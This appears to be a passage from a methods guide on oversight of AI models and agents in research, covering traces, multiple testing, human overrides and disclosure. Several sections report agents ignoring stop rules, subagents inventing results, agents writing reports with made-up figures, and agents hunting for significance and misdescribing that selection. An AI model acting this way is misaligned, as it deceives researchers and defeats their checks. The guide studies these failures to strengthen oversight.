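Software should enforce an agent's stopping points instead of relying on instructions in the prompt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) required an agent to explore for at least 48 hours before it started writing a paper. A subagent, a second agent working for the first, could waive the rule if it rated the exploration as sufficient. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. They report that the agents acknowledged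 such rules early in the run and later ignored them. In the housing study, the real labels should stay in a folder the agent can't open until the statistician releases them.

The software also has to save a trace, which records the agent's actions alongside the model calls in the run log. The trace contains every tool call with its output, every file the agent created, changed or deleted, and every specification it tried, meaning each complete version of the analysis with its choice of articles, variables and statistical model. It must cover subagents too. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, but it had been instructed to double-check their work.

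A final report can look complete even if the agent never opened the data. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), a faulty setup stopped some agents from reading the files, but they still wrote confident reports with invented results. On a well-known dataset about football referees, some agents repeated the published findings from memory. Only the tool calls and their outputs can show whether the numbers in a report came from a calculation.

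### Why the discarded attempts matter

Suppose an agent tests whether opposition is related to 20 irrelevant features of an article, such as the weekday of publication. None of the relationships exists. At the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the agent reports only the significant result, the reader will assume that chance would produce such a result one time in 20, but in a search like this one, chance would produce at least one almost two times in three.

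Twenty versions of the same regression use largely the same articles, so their results are not independent. The risk of a false positive is therefore usually lower than 64%, but choosing the most favourable version still pushes it above 5%. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so applying it requires knowing how many tests the agent ran. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5%.

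Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked it for interesting patterns. The agent ran every pairwise comparison and reported the strongest, a link between more education and fewer leisure activities with a p-value of 0.019. Ten variables would give 45 pairs. If none were related and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be 58%. The output did mention that the agent had compared all the pairs, but a researcher who copied only the last sentence into a paper would leave that out.

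### Do agents search for significant results?

Coding agents often report effects that don't exist when the request invites it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no true effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs, compared with about 5% expected from a single test fixed in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 54%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%.

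The agents sometimes corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this didn't solve the problem. If an agent looks at 40 charts, picks the five most promising comparisons and then corrects for five tests, the correction ignores the other 35. Some agents also claimed not to have selected a result when they had, so their descriptions of their own behaviour were unreliable.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring the selection by replaying the agent. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's original script on each. They sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the original one and those where it is higher. A fresh agent with the same prompt then analyses subsamples from both groups, and they count how often it picks the same analysis. If a₁ is that share in the favourable group and a₀ the share in the other,

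corrected p = p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

Suppose an agent exploring the housing articles reports more opposition on Mondays, with a p-value of 0.03. Fresh agents choose the same analysis in 60% of favourable subsamples and 25% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.2425), or about 0.07, so the finding is no longer significant. If the agents had chosen the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

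In simulations, the correction brought false positives back to near 5%. But it needs many agent runs, and it works poorly for prompts so open that the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice. It also assumes that the code is right and that the researcher did not change the prompt after seeing results. The housing team can avoid needing the correction for its main regression by fixing the specification beforehand. For exploratory findings, a simpler approach is to let the agent search half of the articles and then test whatever it finds on the other half.

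Agents can reach different conclusions even when the question is fixed. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one hypothesis for each of three datasets and specified the quantity to estimate. They varied the model and the prompt, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for significance, and collected 4,946 runs. An AI auditor approved 67% of them. Among the approved runs, the share that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extreme prompts, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive prompt and 23% of those with a neutral one. It caught many bad analyses, but the runs it approved still leaned towards the conclusion the prompt encouraged.

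Human analysts also disagree. When 29 teams tested whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence and nine did not. But those 29 analyses took a lot of coordination, whereas one person can order 29 agent runs in a morning and keep the best. The models that Bertran and colleagues used are about a year old, and Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest ones seem to resist steering by loaded wording, which is somewhat reassuring. However, those same models still searched for a compelling result when asked for one.

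Sometimes the person starts the search for a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people analyse experiments comparing two versions of a product. Some users asked it whether the new version was significantly better in any seven-day period. In some sessions the agent itself suggested removing unfavourable days. The operators now audit finished sessions for searches across outcomes or time windows, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. The housing team could use the same list when it reads a trace, and it should read the researcher's prompts as well as the agent's actions.

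An agent can also change the verdict without changing the statistics. The blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which wording that favoured the hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The analysis was the same, but the agent chose different results to report. The post's account is second-hand, so the figures need some caution, but it is a good reason to specify in the plan which coefficient decides the question.

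When the housing agent has finished, the team reports the planned regression as its main result and lists every other specification from the trace beside it. The spread of those results does not measure uncertainty in the usual sense. Gunsilius and colleagues make this point about a related method that compares a finding with those of agents given other prompts. With that method, adding a few agents with extreme prompts can make the same finding look ordinary, even though the data have not changed.

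### Two research projects run by agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a much larger job than a regression. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing power, and had to write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

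The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was that the agents judged evidence poorly. Both began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. When several detectors failed, the second agent argued that no detector of that kind could work, which one reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agents' own AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half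 of the money for model calls unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a claim look better. The agents dropped their more attractive claims and reported negative results. Of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand, seven expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agents in the simulated-data study may have behaved differently because they had to deliver a compelling finding, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

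Two cases are enough to show that an agent can do the engineering for a project like this, and the logs show in detail how each project went wrong. But two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, since an agent that succeeded three times out of four would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. A third run repeated one of the two research questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. It showed most of the same failings, which makes a fault in the original software a less likely explanation, but the evidence still covers only two questions.

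The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They have released the reviews so that others can judge, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers.

The housing regression is a far narrower task than either project, so these failures don't mean an agent would get it wrong. But they suggest that the team should require approval before the agent drops a hypothesis or changes the question. If the agent reports no difference between large and small schemes, the statistician should check the interval first, because it is wide enough to be consistent with a real gap of 4 points.

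## Giving human reviewers the final decision

The housing team gives human reviewers the final decision on every label, but the reviewers have time to read only about one article in twenty. The team therefore has to decide who may overrule the model, and then check whether the reviewers improve its output.

### Three levels of override

A person can replace one output, withdraw the model from a whole output class, or stop the analysis. The housing team's rules might look like this:

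| Decision | Who may take it | Grounds | Who settles a disagreement | What the team records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one output | Any trained reviewer | The article or the codebook contradicts the output | The other coder, then the project lead | An override record |
| Withdraw the model from an output class | The person responsible for that class in the task register | A failed gate, an untested model version, or the same error in many outputs | The project lead, or the statistician if the project lead is responsible for the class | The evidence, the date, the outputs affected, and who does the task instead |
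| Stop the analysis | Anyone may pause it, and all authors decide whether to resume | Data sent without permission, missing logs, or a finding that depends on output nobody can check | A senior colleague outside the project | The reason, the state of the files, and the conditions for resuming |

Pausing is easier than resuming because a needless pause delays the work by a few days at most. A junior coder who sees interview transcripts going to the wrong company should be able to pause the work without calling a meeting.

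Overrides of single values can be a reason to move up a level when they share a cause. Suppose reviewers replace 30 dwelling numbers, and in 25 of those cases the model had taken the developer's original figure instead of the revised one. Correcting the 30 numbers would leave the same mistake in the articles nobody has read. The second coder should suspend the extraction, revise the prompt and put it through the gate again.

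### The override record

This is the record for the bus-depot article:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Article and output class | 07315, label |
| Original output | yes |
| Human decision | no |
| Reason | Only the quoted residents object, and the newspaper takes no side |
| Reviewer | First coder |
| Date | 18 March 2026 |
| Had the reviewer seen the model's answer? | No |

The team keeps records of reviewers' overrides in a separate file, and the script applies them last so a new model run cannot overwrite them. When the codebook changes, a person decides whether each affected override still stands. A second reviewer may replace an override, but the first record stays in the file.

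The reference labels of the 500 held-out articles must stay out of this file. If someone uses them to fix the model's 50 mistakes in those articles, the corrected labels will match the coders' labels on all 500, and the design-based correction will adjust nothing. The labels for the other 19,500 articles will still contain the model's mistakes, so the estimated share of opposition will be 29.9% instead of 26%. A reviewer should override the label of a held-out article only if the ordinary review would have selected that article anyway and the reviewer does not know its reference label.

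### Why a waiver needs a second person

Unlike an override, a waiver lets model output into the analysis even though it failed its test, so it needs stricter rules.

Suppose one of the 59 randomly drawn summaries leaves out a side of the dispute, so the batch fails. The project lead, who has spent two weeks on the prompt, rereads the summary and decides that the missing argument was minor. That may be true, but the project lead wants to use the summaries and, knowing which one failed, can usually find something unusual about it. If the same person can set the threshold aside after seeing the result, few batches will be rejected.

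Someone who did not write the prompt should therefore make the decision, preferably before anyone knows how the summaries affect the findings. A two-person team can ask a colleague from another project. Whoever decides signs a note giving the threshold, the result, the reason for the waiver and the permitted use, and the paper still reports that the test failed.

A check that nobody has run should not count as passed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes that accountants who want to delegate work to a model should count an unknown result as a failure.

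### What suggestions do to people's labels

Reviewers with full authority may still approve almost everything the model suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion, for example by accepting a label without opening the article. Anchoring is the tendency to be swayed by the first answer one sees, and it can affect even careful reviewers. A reviewer who sees "yes" beside the bus-depot article may read it closely, notice the two angry residents and conclude that the model was right.

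In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how AI suggestions affect people's answers on a subjective task. Their main experiment used 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the pandemic. Five crowdworkers labelled each quotation, choosing from 20 themes. One group saw only the quotation. Three groups also saw GPT-4's labels, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Including repeats with another model and another dataset, 410 people made over 7,000 annotations.

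| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1, measured against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |
| Quotations labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 (plain list) |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

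People took longer with the suggestions, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions made people more confident. They would also have changed a finding by moving "basing decisions on data" from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to joint second.

The rise in F1 shows how much a test can overstate a model's performance when the people who produce the reference labels have seen its output. GPT-4's suggestions were the same in both columns, and only the labels used to grade them had changed. Agreement between annotators rose too, but their judgments were not independent because all five had seen the same suggestions.

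Some of the movement towards GPT-4's suggested labels may have been an improvement. Crowdworkers often disagreed about these themes, and a person choosing from 20 can easily overlook one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their speakers, found that people doing large batches often caught only about half the cases of a given label. The model found some that they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard for separating improvement from anchoring. They also tested crowdworkers with an old model, and trained coders may be harder to sway.

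In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The reviewers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and deliberately included errors. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that violated a definition in the instructions, although the definitions were on every screen.

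Labeling an article "yes" when it merely quotes objectors is an error of this last kind. A reviewer who compares the label with the article will find plenty of opposition in it, and can tell that the label is wrong only by checking the codebook. The housing team should therefore train its reviewers on the difficult rules and test them on articles where those rules affect the label.

Everyone in this study saw a suggestion, so it can't show how people would have done without one, but it does show that the design of the form affects their decisions. People rejected fewer figures when they also had to enter the right figure for each one they rejected. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra step, 66% without). The housing team could make accepting and overturning a label equally laborious by asking the reviewer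 for a supporting sentence from the article in either case.

Beck and colleagues also found that people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics wrongly rejected more correct figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but more than half of the tables that counted towards the results contained an error, so the test favoured anyone inclined to answer "incorrect". With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same tendency to reject figures could do more harm than good.

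### Getting an independent judgement

The simplest remedy is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. In the housing study, the form would show the article and the codebook, save the reviewer's "yes" or "no", and only then reveal the model's label.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order with 12 experts, who rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The experts first rated the videos alone. They then saw an AI's scores, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, leaving 26 usable planted errors. The experts objected to these errors 44% of the time and to correct scores 10% of the time. They noticed 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

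The experts missed more than half the errors but rarely adopted them. The 12 experts gave 312 ratings on the planted items and revised about 21% of them. Of those revisions, 17% moved towards the false score, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings. People who have already committed to an answer can overlook an error without copying it. No group saw the AI's scores first, so Dong and colleagues can't show how much of this protection came from having the experts answer before seeing them. The experts may also have been reluctant to change any answer, right or wrong.

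Reviewers sometimes need the model's explanation, for example to work out why it made a mistake. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one researcher audited 60 randomly chosen passages per code and read the model's rationale for each passage. The researcher was supposed to judge the label from the passage alone, but the paper notes that the rationale may still have influenced the judgement. Recording the judgement before opening the rationale is safer.

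A second model used as the reviewer can also be swayed by an earlier label. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages by whether they followed the rules. Its accuracy on 219 messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label. On another 222 messages that a smaller model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 was right 21.6% of the time without the earlier label and 11.3% with it. A reviewing model should not see the first model's label either.

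The protocol that Huang and colleagues proposed in November 2026 builds these ideas into a fixed sequence for accounting decisions:

1. The accountant records an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level before the model's output becomes visible.
2. The model's answer appears with a source for each claim and a list of what remains uncertain.
3. The accountant states how far they agree, what evidence only one side considered, and where their reasoning differs from the model's.
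4. The accountant signs a conclusion, which may differ from both earlier answers.

Someone must either resolve each disputed claim or accept it with a reason. Otherwise, the accountant must withhold the conclusion. The record keeps the accountant's first estimate, so a later reader can see whether the model changed the accountant's mind. Huang and colleagues have not tested the protocol on accountants. They warn that a mistaken first estimate can itself become an anchor and that people may fill in the required answers without thinking. The human study they outline couldn't show whether making a first estimate helps, because every participant would make one.

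The full sequence suits a few crucial decisions, such as whether to accept a theme that the paper's argument depends on, but it would be excessive for 1,000 yes-or-no labels.

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones. The housing team could mix 50 articles with deliberately wrong labels and 50 with labels it knows are right into the 1,000 it reviews. If the reviewers catch 40 of the 50 errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. Some of the planted errors should be difficult, because a test made up of swapped digits would have overstated how well the reviewers of the greenhouse gas figures were doing. The reviewers should know that some errors were planted, but not where, and the script must remove the planted errors before the analysis.

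Planting errors may not make people more careful. In the greenhouse gas study, half the participants saw three wrong figures at the start, but they were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect either.

The evidence for limiting workload is also indirect. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which anchoring was stronger when people had little time to decide. Reviewing 1,000 articles at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. A limit of 60 articles a day per reviewer would spread this over about 17 working days for one reviewer, or nine for two. To check whether the limit is low enough, the team can compare the share of planted errors caught at the start and end of a session.

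### Choosing what people review

The housing team flags the 1,000 articles where the model assigned its answer the lowest probability. This is a sensible use of limited time, because errors should be more common in those articles. But it won't reveal a rule that the model consistently misapplies. If the model wrongly counts quoted objectors and assigns those answers a high probability, those articles will never reach a reviewer.

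In October 2026, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, published a method that combines low-confidence review with random checks. An auditor reviews every output whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest, say 5%. The aim is to limit the share of all errors that escape review, say to 10%. Each time the auditor finds an error, the threshold changes by

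η × (1 − π − 0.10) / π

where π is the chance that this output had of being reviewed and η is a step size fixed in advance. An error below the threshold was certain to be reviewed, so π is 1 and the threshold falls slightly, by 0.1η. An error found in a random check had π = 0.05 and raises the threshold by 17η. The jump is so large because one error found in a 5% check stands for about 20 above the threshold. Correct outputs leave the threshold where it is.

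The method doesn't need the confidence scores to be accurate, although better scores save more work. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of escaping errors differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/0.05) / number of errors

With 2,000 errors and η = 0.01, the bound is 120/2,000, or 6 percentage points, so between 4% and 16% of the errors would escape. With only 100 errors, the bound would be 120 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The paper also offers a version for rare errors, which limits escaped errors as a share of all outputs.

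They tested the method on several tasks, including labelling the political leaning of news articles, and the share of escaping errors was generally close to the target. In the test closest to qualitative research, two smaller models coded interview transcripts and GPT-5.2 stood in for the human auditor. This test shows that the method can control errors as judged by GPT-5.2, but not how well a person would audit the coding.

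The proof also assumes that the auditor is always right. If a human auditor catches only 80% of the errors they review, 10% of all errors escape because nobody looks at them, and another 18% (a fifth of the remaining 90%) get past the auditor, for a total of 28%, almost three times the target.

The housing team couldn't meet a 10% target anyway, because it only has time to read 1,000 articles. It would need to catch 1,800 of the 2,000 errors, which means reading at least 1,800 articles even if every one turned out to be wrong. Reading 1,000 would catch half the errors at best.

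A team can also review some themes more closely than others. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 model configurations on 150 invented refugee statements about what the speakers needed most. Overall, 32 of the configurations agreed well with the human coders. But physical safety caused a disproportionate share of errors for 13 of the 14 models they examined closely, while medical treatment did so for only three. Safety may be harder to code because people tend to hint at a threat of violence, whereas they tend to name a missing medicine directly.

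Marston and colleagues therefore recommend spot checks for food and medical treatment and systematic review for physical safety, discrimination, income, and water and sanitation. The principle is sound, but they did not test the review scheme itself, and food is a doubtful candidate for light review, since six of the 14 models had trouble with it. (Half of the researchers work for Kobo, which has developed this kind of tool for its own platform, a connection they disclose.)

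The scheme also has a gap if the team sorts statements by the model's labels. When a refugee described being refused treatment because of discrimination, some models labelled the statement as a medical need. A team that closely reviews only statements labelled "discrimination" would miss it. Marston and colleagues recognise that a statement labelled "food" can also describe a safety problem, so the spot checks in the "easy" themes have to look for difficult themes that the model has missed.

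*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the US food assistance programme and illustrates the value of also checking cases the AI does not flag. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 25 to it. The combined approach brought slightly fewer, 24, to the target when the AI flagged 80% of detectable errors but reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors it flagged, because nobody checked a flagged case a second time. These results depend on assumed rates rather than observations of reviewers, but the housing team should still recheck some of the articles its reviewers have already handled.

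### What 200 overturned labels show

The housing reviewers overturn 200 of the 1,000 flagged labels. Applying that 20% rate to all 20,000 articles would suggest 4,000 errors, twice the roughly 2,000 the team expects from its held-out test. The estimate is too high because the team flagged articles for being doubtful. A different flagging rule could have made it too low.

If all 200 decisions are right, about 1,800 errors remain and the error rate falls from 10% to 9%. But the same 200 overturned labels could come from very different reviewers:

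| Reviewers | Errors among the 1,000 | Errors they correct | Correct labels they overturn | Errors left in all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Too trusting | 400 | 200 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Too suspicious | 150 | 115 | 85 | 1,970 |

The suspicious reviewers catch 77% of the errors and wrongly overturn only 10% of the correct labels. But correct labels greatly outnumber errors, even among the flagged articles, so 33 hours of work reduces the total number of errors by just 30. The trusting reviewers remove as many as the perfect ones but leave 200 errors in the articles they have read, and the team may now trust the labels on those articles.

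Reviewers risk overturning correct results. In the greenhouse gas study, one table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular accounting rule, and only 21% of people handled it correctly. Expert review doesn't settle which answer is right either. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert who did not know which codes came from people preferred the human coding 51.5% of the time and the models' coding 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For several codes, the expert sided with the model even though the human coders agreed with one another. Reviewers can be wrong, but they have the final decision because someone has to answer for the result.

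The team therefore has to check the labels after applying the overrides, using a random sample of all 20,000 articles. The coders label the sample without seeing the model's answer, the flag or the reviewer's decision. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research, tested model labels in a similar way. Two people coded the same 100 papers without seeing the model's labels or each other's. On the 88 papers used for the comparison, the model agreed with the human coders 67% to 82% of the time about which problem a paper addressed.

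Researchers can reuse the 500 held-out articles to check the final labels, provided the reviewers don't know the reference labels and nobody used these articles to design the flagging rule or the review. If 49 of the final labels are wrong, the error rate is 9.8%, give or take 2.6 percentage points. This is a fair estimate of the finished dataset's quality, but researchers can't tell from it whether the review helped, because only about 25 of the 500 articles will have been flagged.

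To check the reviewers' decisions, the team can mix 100 articles whose labels the reviewers changed with 100 whose labels they kept, and have a second coder label them all blind. If the reviewers were like the suspicious ones in the table, the second coder would probably support fewer than 60 of the 100 changes. The reviewers and the second coder should then go through the disputed articles with the codebook, since the second coder may also be mistaken.

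Override rates are still useful for finding problems. Suppose the team divides the flagged articles at random between two reviewers, and one overturns 60 of 500 while the other overturns 140. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the reviewers must be applying the codebook differently, though the rates don't show who is right. If one reviewer's rate falls from 25% in the first week to 8% in the third, the later articles may be easier or the reviewer may be tired. Tiredness would be the more likely explanation if the reviewer also caught a smaller share of the planted errors.

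The team should not set a target for override rates, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct labels. A rate of zero doesn't prove that the model is reliable, since a reviewer who accepts every label without reading would also produce that rate.

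## Disclosing model use in the methods section

If the housing team reports that 26% of the articles oppose new construction, readers need to know what the model did, how often it was wrong, what people changed, and how the remaining errors affected the result in order to judge that figure. The team has all this in its records, but 20,000 log entries don't fit in a paper. The methods section should contain whatever could change a reader's mind about a finding. Material for checking what the methods section says goes in the supplement, and files for repeating the calculation go in a public archive.

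| Reader's question | Methods section | Supplement | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Each task and its degree of automation | Task register, with dated changes | Preregistered plan |
| Which configuration produced the output? | Model version, access route, dates, main settings | Full prompts, other settings, processing rules | Run log and scripts |
| How often was it wrong? | Thresholds, results with intervals, failed gates, waivers | Codebook, agreement between coders, errors in each group of articles | Model labels and reference labels for the 500 held-out articles |
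| What did people change? | Number of overrides, and how the team chose what to review | Common reasons for overrides | Override file |
| Did the errors affect the findings? | Main results before and after correction | Every other specification the team tried | Final labels, dwelling numbers and regression code |

### The 14 items of GUIDE-LLM

Feuerriegel and colleagues chose the items of GUIDE-LLM, their checklist for behavioural science, in two rounds of expert voting. Ten organisers drafted 29 items. In autumn 2025, 68 experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include) and commented on the wording. The organisers then dropped an item on environmental impact, merged several others and put the remaining 22 to a second vote, which ended in March 2026. This time 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item, and an item needed more than two thirds of the votes.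 Fourteen passed:

| Item | Votes (of 80) | Answer for the housing study |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, provider, size, exact version and date of access | 80 | example-model-2026-02-10, March 2026, size not published |
| Exact prompts | 79 | In the supplement |
| What the model was for | 78 | Labels, dwelling numbers, summaries, themes, code |
| Settings and number of runs | 75 | Temperature 0, seed 4127, one run |
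| System-wide instructions | 70 | Prompt 7, including the codebook |
| Access and context mode | 68 | API, with a separate call for each article |
| Human validation | 68 | 500 held-out articles, labelled blind |
| Code for the model calls | 68 | In the archive |
| Customisation of the model | 67 | None |
| Memory between sessions | 63 | None |
| Processing of the output | 62 | "Yes." becomes "yes", and a person reads any irregular reply |
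| Personal or sensitive data | 60 | Published articles only |
| Degree of automation | 59 | Model labels all articles, people test 500 and review 1,000 |
| Funding and other competing interests | 58 | None, the team paid for the calls |

The other eight items are optional in the online version. Conversation transcripts received 53 votes, one short of the threshold. The rest were systematic bias in the model that could affect the conclusions (48), ethical implications (45), leakage of test material into the model's training data (45), computing resources (44), reasons for choosing the model (43), comparison with other models or methods (39), and reasons for the prompt design (29).

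Optional items can still be important. Several experts told the organisers informally that they had voted against items they valued because those items did not apply to every study. In the housing study, false "yes" labels were concentrated in articles about large schemes and created a false gap of 12 points. The team could complete all 14 required items, reporting 90% accuracy under human validation, without mentioning this problem. The item that covers it, on systematic bias, is optional. Transcripts are similarly important for any study that uses an agent, because readers otherwise can't see the analyses the agent tried and discarded. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept source code, configuration files or a structured description where an agent's exact prompts are impractical to report.

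The voting procedure has some weaknesses. The experts became co-authors of the checklist, which gave them a reason to take part but also a stake in the result. Sixty-eight of the 80 worked in North America or Europe. In the second vote, the experts could not abstain, even on items outside their field. They suggested few new items, and the organisers adopted none, so the list largely reflects what ten people thought of at the start. The vote measures what experts want to read in a paper, and nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the checklist are more reliable.

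Medical researchers have their own checklist, TRIPOD-LLM. In Feuerriegel and colleagues' comparison, it covers the patients, the medical task, the model's intended role in care and its usability in a clinic. A hospital testing a model that extracts diagnoses from patient records would need to report all of this, but most of it has no counterpart in a study of newspapers. TRIPOD-LLM gives less guidance on uses common in social science, such as labelling texts for moral language or simulating survey participants. Feuerriegel and colleagues were justifying a new checklist, so they had reason to stress the differences. Both checklists cover the model version and human oversight.

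### A methods paragraph for the housing study

A vague statement about the housing study might read:

> We used ChatGPT to assist with coding the articles. The authors reviewed all output and take full responsibility for the content.

"Coding" could mean labelling articles or writing software, and "ChatGPT" is not a model version. The second sentence is reassuring but hard to believe, since checking every label would mean reading for about 667 hours. The same invented team could instead write:

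> We used a large language model (example-model-2026-02-10) to label whether each of 20,000 articles opposes new construction, extract the number of dwellings, summarise the arguments, propose themes and draft the regression code. We called it through the developer's API from 2 to 9 March 2026, at temperature 0. We wrote the codebook ourselves, developed the prompts (see supplement) on 200 articles, and preregistered the configuration, thresholds and regression before testing. Two coders labelled another 500 randomly drawn articles without seeing the model's labels. Precision was 76.7% (95% interval 69.3–82.7%) and recall 88.5% (81.8–92.9%). Our plan required lower bounds of 65% for precision and 85% for recall. The lower bound for recall fell short, so we used the labels only for corrected estimates and for finding articles to read. Of the 35 false positives, 30 concerned large schemes.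 Three of 300 dwelling numbers were wrong (limit 8), and 2 of 200 "not stated" answers had missed a number (limit 4). The summaries failed because 1 of 59 left out a side of the dispute, so we discarded them and extracted each side's arguments instead. Those extractions passed on new articles. The project lead accepted, changed or rejected each theme. We waived no threshold. Reviewers read the 1,000 articles with the least certain labels, recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, and changed 200 labels. Of the 500 test articles, 49 still had a wrong label. A design-based correction using those 500 articles changed the estimated share of opposition from 30% to 26% (±2.8 points), and the gap between large and small schemes from 12 points to 0 (±5.5). A statistician tested the code on simulated data, and a colleague wrote the regression again independently.

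From this paragraph a reader can roughly check the main result. Multiplying the model's share of "yes" labels by precision gives the share of articles it correctly labelled "yes", and dividing by recall adds the opposing articles it missed:

0.30 × 0.767 / 0.885 ≈ 0.26

To check the gap between large and small schemes in the same way, the reader needs the error counts for each group, which are in the supplement.

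If the journal allows only 150 words, the team can move the dwelling numbers and the code checks to the supplement. The failed gates and the correction should stay in the paper, because readers are least likely to look for them and the team is most tempted to leave them out.

### What publishers require

ACM, an association of computer scientists that publishes journals and conference papers, separates analysis from writing more clearly than most. Its current authorship policy, quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, requires authors to describe in detail in the methods section any AI use that bears on their conclusions, but no longer requires them to disclose help with writing. ACM (2023) had required authors to disclose all generated content, and its sample acknowledgement listed text, tables, code and data together. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*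 (2026), a commentary from June, argues that the problem is unaccountable papers, not AI-written ones. ACM can reject or retract a paper over integrity problems caused by AI, and it holds every named author responsible.

The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) still requires authors to disclose both kinds of use. In a November editorial, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced that every published manuscript must state which AI tools the authors used and for what tasks. Their own statement discloses that one of them used Google searches, which come with AI overviews. Oxford University Press (OUP) updated its guidelines in September. Heaton (2026) writes in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* that OUP's book and journal authors must be open about "any significant use" and verify anything the tools generate.

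Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* quotes a PLOS rule requiring authors to name the AI tools in the methods section, describe how they used them and explain how they evaluated the validity of the output. Routledge (2026), in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, announced changes to PLOS's policies on 2 December, so authors should check the current wording before they submit.

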